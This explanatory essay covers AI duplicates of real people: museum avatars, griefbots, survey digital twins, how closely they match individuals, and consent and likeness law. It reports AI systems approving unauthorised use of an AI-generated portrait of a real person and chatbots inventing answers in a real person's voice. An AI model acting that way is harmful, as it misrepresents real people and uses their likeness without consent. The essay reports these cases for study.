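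They go further and argue that colleagues, who have no independent access to the person's views, cannot learn when such an agent is likely to be wrong. That argument fits duplicates of the dead much better, but it seems too strong for an office, where the colleague can ask Maya when she gets back. He may hesitate, since questioning her agent can feel like questioning her, but after a few conversations with her he should have some idea of when to trust it.

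The proposal comes from early design work, and Andersson and Elmqvist have not yet tested it with users. A twin agent is supposed to reflect Maya's style of communication, but the better it does so, the more easily people will mistake its messages for hers. Relayed views would be easier to separate from inferred ones if the agent wrote in a plain style of its own. That might be fine for a question about a product launch, but it would remove much of what a mourner wants from a griefbot.

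### The cost in immersion

The three striking workers in Copenhagen differed in how they handled questions that the museum's material did not cover. Lars gave a standard reply that he knew nothing about that. Jørgen changed the subject to something in the material. Erik had no instructions for such questions, so ChatGPT could make up an answer.

Most people preferred Erik. Lars could not answer questions such as "What is your favorite food?" or "Do you have any pets?", and his standard reply soon frustrated people. Two testers from the museum's education team, who had worried about misinformation beforehand, also much preferred Erik.

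This was a small study, and making up a favourite food does little harm when the worker never existed, but a duplicate of a real painter that did the same would be making a false statement about her. But Engstrøm and Løvlie also mention a major European art museum whose duplicate of an artist was so tightly limited to its sources that one critic called the conversations "profoundly meaningless". *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a museum chatbot that plays an ancient Egyptian mummified animal. When asked to talk like a pirate, it stayed serious and returned to the history of the object, which a museum might reasonably be happy with.

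People may dislike the gaps in an archive more than the restriction itself. *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses* (Kolb and Kranzlmüller, 2021) found that people enjoyed an interactive recorded testimony more when the software matched their questions correctly more often. If the person is still alive, a museum can fill many of the gaps by recording more answers. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *New Dimensions in Testimony*, interviewers planned to ask survivors many questions that nobody had asked them before. The Copenhagen results suggest that such interviews should cover food and pets as well as history.

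Checking answers also takes time. Talk to TR took 2.8 seconds on average to start speaking, and its designers decided that no safety check should ever make it stall. By default, the check on the AI Roosevelt's lines runs while it is speaking and does not block them, so a visitor may hear an invented sentence before any software has reviewed it. Recorded clips avoid this problem because people can approve them in advance.

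### What a curated archive leaves out

A duplicate that quotes its sources accurately can still misrepresent the person if the sources are unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an archive built around Roosevelt's correspondence favours his view of events and those of the people he wrote to. Recorded Holocaust testimony is biased towards survivors who were children or teenagers at the time. Kozlovski and Makhortykh add that some survivors get more attention because they were especially articulate or because their stories suit particular audiences.

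Most people's archives also contain more about their public lives than their private ones. The few scenes that the audit confirmed in Renze's book were almost all well-documented facts about her career or stories she had told publicly for years. A duplicate limited to such material might be reliable about her jobs but say little about her friendships.

Approving sources can make the bias worse. In the 1920s Henry Ford's newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, published a long series of antisemitic articles. Suppose a company museum built a duplicate of Ford from his letters and speeches but did not approve the newspaper as a source. The duplicate's sources would all be authentic and its quotations exact, so visitors could check its answers and find them correct. It might therefore play down his antisemitism more convincingly than Historical Figures Chat did.

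The distortion comes from the choice of sources, so stricter controls on the duplicate's wording would not help. The museum could publish a list of what the archive contains, what it leaves out and who decided. Historians could then see that the newspaper was missing. If a visitor asks about antisemitism, the duplicate should also be able to tell them that its archive excludes relevant material and where to find it.

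## How closely duplicates match the person

A duplicate will get questions that the person never answered, however complete its archive is. Fidelity, or how closely a duplicate's answers match the person's own, comes in several kinds, and a duplicate can have one kind without the others.

Suppose a visitor asks the painter's duplicate whether artists should take money from oil companies. Its style is faithful if it words the answer as she would have, perhaps in short, impatient sentences. Its facts are faithful if it correctly reports that an oil company once paid for one of her exhibitions. Its opinion is faithful if it disapproves of such money, as she did. Its choices are faithful if it would turn down the commissions she would have turned down. People sometimes accept things they condemn, so a duplicate can match her opinion without matching her choices.

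A duplicate can also match a group without matching anyone in it. If most painters of her generation disapproved of oil money, a model given only her age and profession would probably get her opinion right. It would give wrong answers to the questions on which she disagreed with the others, which may be the ones visitors most want to ask.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely language models can imitate social media users, members of chat groups and characters from novels in several respects. When GPT-5 had to pick a person's real reply out of four, it was right 71.2% of the time. When it had to write the reply itself, a judging model preferred its reply to three decoys only 48.5% of the time. The models did best on vocabulary and opinions, and worst on tone and on remembering earlier events. People find the task hard too. On a smaller set of questions, the majority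 vote of human judges was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.

### Sounding right and answering right

A person's style shows in almost every message she sends, so a model can learn it from a few hundred of them. But her opinion of a particular film may appear once in ten years of messages or not at all.

Shi and colleagues tested style with prompts such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and personal knowledge with prompts such as a favourite holiday. Acquaintances rated each chat partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). A fine-tuned model scored about 3.5 on both kinds of prompt. When the researchers added a searchable memory of the person's past, its score rose to 4.17 on personal knowledge and fell to 3.19 on style, though both changes could be due to chance. GPT-4o had comparable access to the person's memories but passed as human in only 5% of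 chats, because its replies were too polished and enthusiastic. These ratings measure how human the replies seemed, so a confident false memory could also have scored well.

Strangers and friends can disagree about which duplicate is best. Strangers in the study by Guo and colleagues preferred a version with a memory but no fine-tuning, but friends ranked versions of that kind among the least convincing. A museum that tested duplicates only on visitors might therefore choose the wrong one.

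One of their examples shows that an imitation can match a person's choice but not the reason for it. Asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones because "you get to meet all kinds of people". The fine-tuned version chatted pleasantly but didn't choose. The imitation that friends ranked highest also preferred big cities, but because small ones are too slow. A test that recorded only the choice would have marked that answer correct.

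### Scaling by the person's own consistency

The best-known measurement began with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

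The first version of the study reported a score of 85%, which many readers took to mean that the model got 85% of answers right. It was in fact a ratio:

scaled score = (share of answers the model matched) ÷ (share the person matched two weeks later)

The reason for scaling is sound. If someone changes a fifth of her own answers within a fortnight, it is unfair to expect a duplicate to match all of them. But the ratio makes weak methods look good, as the figures in the November 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5, make clear. The last two columns follow from the first:

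| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Scaled score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer earns a scaled score of 75%. The last column is more informative because it uses that score as its baseline. By this measure, a two-hour interview took the model halfway from the baseline to matching a person's answers as consistently as the person repeats them. That is a real achievement, but a much less impressive one than the scaled score of 87% suggests.

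A duplicate can match a person's answers more often than her own answers match each other. If someone answers yes four times in five, at random, two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a duplicate that always answers yes will match her answers 80% of the time. The score covers only questionnaires, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure whether a duplicate resembles the person in conversation or over a long period.

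### Nineteen studies of survey twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave survey twins a harder test. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, finances and background, and predicted what that person would do in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Across the studies, the researchers compared 1,784 people with their twins on a total of 164 outcomes.

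Accuracy was scored by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is one step off out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly more than the 0.746 averaged by a model given just 14 demographic facts about each person. A model given no information about them averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

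Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. This shows whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that did so too. The average correlation was 0.197. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of answers that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for:

r² = 0.197² ≈ 0.039

The twins therefore accounted for about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. But on one question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation reached 0.555, which means the twins accounted for about 31% of the differences.

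Predictions can be equally accurate but differ in correlation, because accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while correlation measures how well the predictions track differences between people. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model that uses only demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins with the full data predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

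How closely a duplicate appears to match a person also depends on whether answers are compared across people or across questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that when duplicates' answers to a single question were compared with those of the real people, the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. Correlations across one person's answers to many questions were much higher. High correlations across questions are easier to achieve because nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others, and a model can learn that pattern without any information about the individual.

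The twins also erred in particular directions. Their answers showed more trust in other people, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms, than their human counterparts' answers did. An employer that consulted duplicates of its staff about new monitoring software might get more approval than the staff would give.

### What the twins miss

A low correlation might only mean that people answer carelessly, in which case no duplicate could do better. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this with data from people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into four parts:

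answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + her particular view of this question + noise

Suppose people rate opera 4 out of 10 on average. One woman rates most things a point higher than others, and she particularly likes opera, which adds another 3.5. Her stable rating is 8.5, but because of noise she gives it a 9 one month and an 8 the next.

Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answers and divided the remaining variation into three parts. Noise accounted for 38.8%, people's general tendencies for 6.4%, and their views on particular questions for 54.8%. The model captured about a tenth of the variation in views on particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of it, so much of it was predictable.

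In all four data sets the researchers examined, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the model, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The models did capture something about individuals, but the match was small. It almost vanished when the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to somebody else. Most of the models' accuracy came from reflecting how people usually answer.

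Fine-tuning made the twins differ from one another about as much as real people do, but their answers reflected each person's views less closely. In the data from the 19 studies, the spread of the model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the variation the model captured in people's particular views fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

### A more encouraging result from Germany

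*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026) reported much better results. For each of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey, models received up to 766 of the person's answers and predicted 183 other answers. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, which corresponds to about 35% of the variation.

The questions probably explain much of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their 183 questions at random from the same survey as the answers given to the model, so each question was likely to be closely related to some of those answers. Only 3.8% of the questions concerned attitudes, values and personality, while many more were about migration, housing, work and income, where one fact often implies another. For example, someone who reports paying rent is unlikely to own her home. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations,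 where such deductions are rarer.

Both results can be right, because a duplicate may be good at filling in missing facts about a person's life but poor at predicting how that person would react to something new.

### Choices

Park and colleagues also had their participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. Predictions from the interview and survey together were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

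Models also tend to choose the sensible option more often than people do. In one vaccine scenario tested by Zhang and Ma, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model. A doctor who used duplicates of her patients to predict who would refuse treatment could badly underestimate how many would.

### Authentic sources, unfaithful answers

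The twins in these studies were built from answers that the people themselves had recently given for research, so there was no doubt about what the sources said or who wrote them. If authentic material were enough to make new answers faithful, these twins should have matched the people very closely.

A source helps a duplicate match a person only on the questions it bears on. According to Park and colleagues, the two-hour interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model had to rely on what people in general think. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern. Their model captured about a quarter of people's particular views on ten questions about government policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions.

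This should make a museum more confident about some of its duplicate's answers than about others. If the painter wrote often about teaching, the duplicate may extrapolate quite well to a new question about art schools. Her letters about teaching will help little with a question about nuclear power, even if an archivist has carefully verified them.

Summaries can lose information. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave their models either a person's original answers or a written portrait based on them. When all the data was available, every model was more accurate with the original answers. One woman answered that a statement did "not apply at all" to her, the lowest of six options. Her portrait left out the strength of that answer and described her as not getting annoyed. A deployer who replaces an archive with a short biography may lose similar detail.

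Old sources raise a different problem, because people change. A duplicate built from sixty years of letters could easily give a visitor an opinion the painter abandoned at thirty. Guo and colleagues found that their duplicate's wording came closer to the volunteer's as they added more messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then stopped improving. Telling a model the date may not solve the problem. Zhang and Ma gave their twins dates and news from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, and this made little difference to how well the twins predicted people's answers.

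### Will newer models close the gap?

These faults do not appear to be limited to old models. Peng and colleagues got their main results with GPT-4.1, which is far less capable than today's models, but they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of their variations raised the average correlation above 0.232, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in September. Newer models and richer information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to ask. In November, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reported that many models predicted personality scores close to those people typically get. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, an older model.

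The best evidence that a duplicate can follow the individual more than the model's own defaults comes from the revised study by Park and colleagues. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those of a version of itself with no information about the person (75%) more often than they matched the person's (61%). When it had the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the person more often (73%) than the uninformed version (64%).

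Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better still, matching 75.2% of answers. Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning made things worse, but the training was different. Park and colleagues trained their model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. That is possible with a fixed survey, but a museum doesn't have a thousand other painters' answers to every question a visitor might ask. When Ahn and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments, it did well on those experiments but about as well as an ordinary model, or worse, on 40 others.

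Specialised models may eventually do better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduced one such model, Chiron, in November. On one set of tasks involving people absent from its training data, Chiron was 53.4% accurate, compared with 48.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 47.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Selecting a person's past answers more carefully is also promising. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of those answers are relevant to each new question. None of the tested methods that used the person's whole record detectably outperformed this one.

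The gap is therefore narrowing for attitudes close to those the sources cover, but there is much less sign of this for choices or unfamiliar subjects. Better models can make better use of the material a person left, but if none of it bears on a question, even a perfect model could only estimate what someone like her would probably say.

### What to test before release

A deployer can't apply these scores to its own duplicate, because they depend on the person, the sources and the questions. The museum has to test its duplicate against answers that weren't used to build it. If the painter is alive, she can answer 100 questions of the kind visitors ask, and answer them again two weeks later. If she is dead, the museum can hold back some of her letters and interviews before it builds the duplicate. It should hold back whole subjects rather than random pages, because a random page may have a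 near-copy elsewhere in the archive.

Some of the questions should be about her unusual views. Otherwise, a duplicate that gives the typical answer for a painter of her age will pass.

The museum should also test the same model with only a short biography. Suppose the painter repeats 80% of her own answers, the biography version matches 60% of them and the full duplicate matches 70%. The duplicate's scaled score is 88% (70 divided by 80), but adding the archive closed only half the gap between the biography version and the painter's own consistency. With 100 questions, the 70% is also uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the museum shouldn't rely on a small advantage.

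People who knew the painter should judge the duplicate's answers, rating style, facts, opinions and reasons separately. They could also compare each answer with unlabeled answers to the same question from her and several other painters, and pick the closest. If they pick hers no more often than they would by chance, the duplicate answers like painters in general, even if it has her voice.

The results should distinguish between questions that the archive answers and questions that it doesn't. If one question in five is of the second kind, a duplicate that matches her on 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second scores 78% overall. The museum ought to make the duplicate decline questions of the second kind or quote the nearest thing she said, but it might see no need to if it looked only at the overall score.

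A duplicate that acts for someone should be tested on its choices as well as its opinions. Before Maya's duplicate accepts any deadlines, her employer could give it requests she received last year and compare its decisions with hers. The employer should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, because a new version may make different decisions from the same data.

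## Consent and permission to use a likeness

Even if Maya's duplicate makes exactly the decisions she would make, her employer doesn't have permission to run it unless she agreed to it. Philosophers list consent among the conditions for an acceptable duplicate, but anyone drafting a permission form also needs to know what to include in it.

### What a permission should specify

Suppose the painter is alive and the museum asks her to approve its duplicate. She could quickly sign a sentence such as "I agree to an AI version of me", but it would settle almost nothing. She and the museum could later disagree about any of these points:

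| Point | Too vague | Clear enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | "The family agrees" | The painter, after advice from her own lawyer |
| Data | "Her archive" | Her published interviews and her letters up to 1990, but not her diaries |
| Uses | "Educational purposes" | Answering questions about her life and work in her cloned voice, with no advertising |
| Audience | "The public" | Visitors inside the museum, but not users of its website |
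| Period | "In perpetuity" | Two years from the opening |
| Ending | Nothing | She can end it by email; the museum switches it off within a day and deletes the voice profile within a month |

People need to answer separately which of their data may be used and what it may be used for. A painter may let historians read her diaries but not want a duplicate to speak from them. She may also allow a duplicate that writes like her but refuse one that uses her voice.

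Consent also has to be freely given. If Maya's manager asks to duplicate her, she may worry that refusing would hurt her career. For this reason, European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give valid consent to an employer's use of their data.

*Digital Replicas, Part II*, by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, recommends legal safeguards for people who license their likeness: representation by a lawyer, strict limits on the licence's term and use, and a permanent right to speak in their own voice. Without the last safeguard, an actress who sold exclusive rights to her voice might need the buyer's permission to record an audiobook.

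### Voice actors on consent and pay

Voice actors have signed away rights to recordings of their voices for decades, so their experience shows how permissions go wrong. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 professional voice actors with 4 to 20 years of experience.

One of them was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He received a fee for a single session and a yearly payment for not working for competitors. His contract, which no lawyer had reviewed for him, allowed use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He learned from his daughter and a friend that other companies were renting his voice. It was used in commercials, explainer videos and a video game, and he received no further pay. He later renegotiated, but he told the researchers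 that because of the original deal he was still paid far less than the assistant's female voice, who reportedly earns about $250,000 a year.

His contract clearly covered everything, forever, which shows that a permission can be precise about its scope and still be a bad deal.

Contract terms don't always reach the people who need to see them. In one audiobook contract, the clause allowing the publisher to replicate the narrator's voice was in an appendix that the publisher signed and the actor didn't see. A video game contract had a clause against AI, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the actor's voice anyway. A restriction is of little use if the people who receive the recording don't know about it.

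Actors make some recordings, such as auditions, before they have any contract. Sharma and colleagues list five actors who heard their audition recordings in released work. A few actors had tried adding beeps to their samples to make them harder to reuse, but most rejected this because it could keep them from getting the job.

The actors see perpetual buyouts as a warning sign unless the fee is high. They complain that some clients now use AI for "pick-ups", small corrections that clients used to rehire the actor to record. One participant pointed out that actors sign away the right to a performance, not to their "voice print". The fee for reading a script does not cover building a system that can read others in the actor's voice.

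Many actors now attach a standard AI clause from NAVA, a voice actors' association, to their contracts. The clause works better for those who can afford to turn work down. One actor turned down a job after the television client refused to confirm to the actor's agent that it would not use the recording for AI. Few of the 20 actors interviewed had a lawyer or union to support them. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, but most would be hard for a newcomer to detect.

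### Answers nobody foresaw

Suppose the painter permits her duplicate to answer questions about her life and work. A year later the government proposes to close the art school where she taught, and visitors ask the duplicate whether they should sign a petition to save it. She never considered whether the duplicate could support a campaign on her behalf, but the museum could argue that her permission covers the question because it relates to her life.

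Ren cites Pistilli and Trevelin's argument that consent given at one moment cannot cover open-ended future outputs. The painter can partly address this by approving kinds of answers and deciding in advance what happens to the rest. For example, the duplicate could decline all questions about current politics, and the museum could send her a list of the declined questions every few months so she could decide which to allow.

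New technology raises the same problem. If the museum replaces the model with one that can sing, flirt or comfort a crying visitor, the original permission might not forbid it. A careful permission would treat each new ability as a new use, whereas the voice-assistant actor's contract treated new abilities as already covered.

If the painter develops dementia or dies, the museum can no longer ask her. The permission should therefore state whether the duplicate may keep answering the kinds of question she had already approved, and nobody should treat her silence as approval of new ones. The museum can still quote what she said.

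### Heirs who disagree

Suppose the painter has died without leaving instructions. Her son wants the duplicate because it would bring people to her work, but her daughter is sure their mother would have hated it.

The law may give both the son and the daughter a say without resolving their dispute. In California, if someone dies leaving a spouse and children but no instructions about their likeness, the spouse gets half of the right and the children share the other half. If the painter's husband sided with the daughter, the two would hold three quarters of the right. If he sided with neither, the son and daughter would be deadlocked.

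Owning a share in the right also doesn't show that an heir knows what the painter wanted. A friend who discussed the subject with her might be a better witness than either child. Evidence of her wishes, such as a letter refusing to let anyone copy her voice, should come first.

If there is no such evidence, the museum has a good reason to treat the disagreement as a refusal. It can build the duplicate later, but it may be unable to get her cloned voice back once it has spread. The drawback of this rule is that one estranged relative can block a harmless exhibit for decades. A museum could reduce this drawback by offering the son something the daughter objects to less, such as a display with readings from the letters in a narrator's voice.

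The son might use a private griefbot without anyone else ever hearing it. His sister would then have a weaker objection than she would to a public exhibit, unless he built the griefbot from her letters to their mother.

The painter could have prevented most of this by naming one person to decide and listing a few uses she would never accept. Ren reports Shi and DiFranzo's related argument that when services for recreating the dead treat authorisation as part of the upload, they settle who has authority at the moment of creation. For example, if the son ticks a box when he uploads the letters, his sister has no later chance to object.

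### A historical figure

Theodore Roosevelt died in 1919 and could not have consented to a talking duplicate. No living person knew him or knows what he would have thought of it, so no one can consent for him as the painter's children might for her.

Laws usually protect a dead person's likeness for a fixed number of years. California protects a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. Denmark's 2025 draft would protect a likeness for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Anne Frank died in 1945, so either term would have ended by 2015, but her friend Hannah Goslar lived until 2022. A fixed term is easy to apply, but it is only a rough guide to whether anyone who could be hurt is still alive.

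When a person cannot give permission, the deployer should not present someone else's support as a substitute. The label "Made with the support of the Roosevelt family" may be accurate, but visitors could take it to mean that Roosevelt would have approved. A museum can instead say that he could not be asked and explain why it thinks the duplicate is worthwhile anyway.

### A voice that only sounds like hers

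Suppose a company asks an actress to license her voice and she refuses. The company then hires another woman who sounds very similar, pays her fairly and clones her voice with her full consent, but listeners think they are hearing the actress.

American courts faced the issue of imitating a person's voice without permission before voice cloning existed. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial. When she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to voice the system, complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said it had used another actress's voice and had not intended to imitate Johansson.

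A sensible test for whether a company needs an actress's permission to use a voice like hers would consider both resemblance and intention. If resemblance alone were enough, a woman who happened to sound like a star would need the star's permission to license her own voice. A company could avoid liability under a test of intention alone by keeping its plans out of its emails. To check resemblance, the company could play the voice to people who know the actress's work, without naming her, and ask who is speaking. If many of them name her, the company should change the voice or ask for her permission. It has little excuse for doing neither if it also told its casting agency to find someone who sounded like her, or used her name in its marketing.

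Under the Danish draft, protection depended mainly on whether an imitation was likely to confuse people. According to Mondaq, the draft protected performers only against realistic deepfakes that people might mistake for the real performer, such as an imitation of a musician's voice. It would not cover a tribute band's live concert, since the audience knows the original band will not appear.

### Friends in the archive

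The painter can approve the use of her own letters, but not the replies her friends wrote. The same problem arose with the thousands of people in Wellyanto's chat archive. Asking all of them for permission might be impossible, and a few have probably died or changed their numbers.

The museum could delete everything the friends wrote, but this would remove some context and would not fully protect them. If the painter once wrote "Tom is drinking again", filtering by author would keep that sentence because she wrote it, even though it reveals Tom's secret.

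A better approach is to separate what the model may read from what it may repeat. The museum could keep a friend's question so that the model understands the painter's answer, but remove names and details about health, money and sex from anything the duplicate can draw on. It should ask the few people who appear most often, such as her sister, for permission, and give everyone else a way to have passages removed. This would be a lot to ask of a grieving son using a private griefbot, but not of the company that sells him the service.

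This case also poses a problem for the view that everyone should own their duplicate. Fenwick and Jurcys, in Tech Policy Press, argue that a duplicate is an extension of the person, who should have ultimate rights over its use, transfer and deletion. (Jurcys co-founded a company that sells personal data technology.) If the painter's duplicate depends partly on her sister's letters, the painter can't have ultimate rights over all of it without overriding her sister's rights.

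### Ren's five controls

In these cases permission has to be checked again after the first signature. Ren calls this treating consent as "continuing governance" and proposes five controls, each with a test that an outsider could run:

- *Scope*: the system checks each use against the permitted purpose, channel, duration and form. The test is whether it blocks a request outside them.
- *Provenance*: people can trace the material and its changes to a recorded origin. Adding this record should not change the decision about permission.
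- *Attribution*: information about AI origin and the relevant rights stays with the output. The test is whether the output carries it.
- *Settlement*: the system records each use and reconciles it with the agreed terms. The test is whether usage, price and payout match.
- *Revocation*: the person can narrow or withdraw permission, with a defined effect. The test is whether the system blocks requests made afterwards.

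Settlement would have let the voice-assistant actor learn about the rentals from a statement instead of from his daughter, but it would not have raised his rate. The controls enforce whatever terms the parties agreed to, good or bad, and they don't determine which of the painter's children should agree to them.

#### The pilot

In November 2026 Ren tested three of the controls (scope, provenance and revocation) in 1,014 runs on five AI systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. Each run gave a system a picture of Ren, a request from a fictional company's marketing team and, in text, a licence record or a note that none existed. The company wanted the picture for a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Most runs also included a rule that any use needs the person's valid authorisation for that purpose at that time. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification.

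With the rule, the systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main set of runs. Across all the runs that tested only the licence record, they allowed none of the 540 requests that lacked valid permission. These included requests where Ren had refused, withdrawn permission or permitted only the other purpose, and some where the company claimed she had agreed verbally.

When no licence was on file, ChatGPT nearly always asked for verification, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly blocked the request. Both responses prevent misuse, but only a request for verification gives the company a way to get consent.

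Without the rule, the systems wrote a brief for the advertisement in 12 of the 75 runs that lacked valid permission. ChatGPT wrote 9 of the 12 and added a caveat about the licence each time, but a caveat doesn't help much if the marketing team already has the brief. In this part of the test, no system wrote a brief when Ren had refused or withdrawn permission, so all 12 came from runs where the licence was missing, mismatched or merely claimed.

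The systems wrongly allowed more requests when the prompt included a provenance record. With no licence and the rule in force, they wrongly allowed 0 of 29 requests without a record, 5 of 30 with one, and 8 of 30 when the record named the company as the file's copyright holder.

All 13 wrongful approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of Ren, and none involved the genuine photograph. The portrait's record described it as AI-generated. The systems approved the use on the grounds that an AI-generated picture showed nobody real, and one response stated that "no real person's likeness authorization is required". But the picture was a recognisable portrait of a real person, and the prompt referred to the person shown in it. The systems did not treat the record as a licence, and 9 of the 13 responses also stated that the use was not authorised.

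If this mistake is common, better labelling could make unauthorised duplicates easier to approve. Ren recommends that policies explicitly cover AI-generated depictions of identifiable people, and that reviewers identify the person shown before considering where the file came from. When the record showed that Ren had explicitly refused, the systems allowed none of 30 requests, even with the provenance record. People may therefore be safer with a registered refusal than with no entry, which seems unfair to those who have never heard of the register.

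The pilot shows that the mistake can happen but not how often it does. It used one person, one AI-generated portrait and three runs of each combination. The 540 correct decisions came from repeating a small number of prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 540 independent decisions would be. The systems read records as plain text and did not have to detect forged ones. Their decisions were about pictures, so the results may not apply to a voice or a live conversation.

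Ren has a commercial interest in the subject through a project with the cloud company Volcengine on the authorised AI use of artists' likenesses. According to the paper, the project did not determine the results. Ren alone made the final judgements in the runs without a rule, but a fixed key determined whether responses were right in the runs with the rule. The paper includes the prompts, so other researchers could repeat the test with their own faces.

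### What withdrawal can achieve

The pilot's systems blocked every request made after a person withdrew consent, because they only had to check for the word "withdrawn". Removing a person from software already trained on her data is much harder, and the difficulty depends on how the builder made the duplicate.

If the museum runs the duplicate on its own computers and the painter withdraws her permission, the museum can switch it off within minutes. Visitors can then no longer talk to it, even if its files remain on the disks.

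With retrieval, the museum can delete her letters and the index that the software searches, so the model can no longer look them up. The museum also has to delete backups, cached prompts and logs of old conversations, any of which may contain text from the letters.

The museum can also delete the numerical profile used to clone her voice, which is a small file. But her interviews are public, and anyone with a few seconds of her speech can make another profile. To prevent this, a voice-cloning company would have to recognise her voice when somebody uploads it, which may require keeping the kind of profile she asked it to delete. If so, she would have to choose between having her profile deleted and having the company block new clones of her voice.

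Fine-tuning is harder to undo because training spreads what the model learns across many of its internal numbers, and nobody can identify which ones hold a particular letter. If the museum fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on her letters alone, it can delete that copy and keep the original. If a company trained one speech model on a thousand actors, it can't remove what the model learned from one actor without affecting the rest. It could retrain the model without that actor's recordings, which is thorough but expensive.

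Machine unlearning, which takes less computation, adjusts the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on her data. The result is difficult to verify, because a model that no longer imitates her when someone types her name may still do so when given a sample of her voice.

The worst case is when other people have copies. If the museum published the model for download, it can take down its own page but can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Clips that visitors recorded will also keep circulating unless platforms remove them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that once voice data is embedded in models and spread across platforms, it is nearly impossible to trace or retract.

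The museum's decisions before training therefore determine what withdrawing permission can achieve. If it keeps the model on its own computers, trains a separate copy for her alone and records every file it uses, it can honour nearly all of a withdrawal. If the permission lets the museum publish the model, the museum can't keep a promise to delete it.

### Likeness rights as they stand

In the United States, people have mostly relied on the right of publicity, which *Is This Real?* describes as a protection against unauthorised commercial use of a name, likeness, voice or other identifying attribute. It varies from state to state. Lawmakers in several places have added or proposed rules aimed at AI:

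| Law | What it protects | After death |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024 | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice | At least 10 years, and longer if the commercial use continues |
| California's likeness laws, extended to digital replicas from January 2025 | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness in commerce; replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings | 70 years |
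| NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress | Voice and visual likeness | Up to 70 years in the 2025 version |
| Danish bill of October 2026 | Realistic imitations of appearance, voice and performances | 50 years in the earlier draft |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018 | All data about an identifiable person | None, though member states may add rules |

Tennessee's law covers any sound that people can readily identify with a particular individual, even if it is not a recording of them, so it should help the actress whose voice a company imitated. The law also applies to people who distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses.

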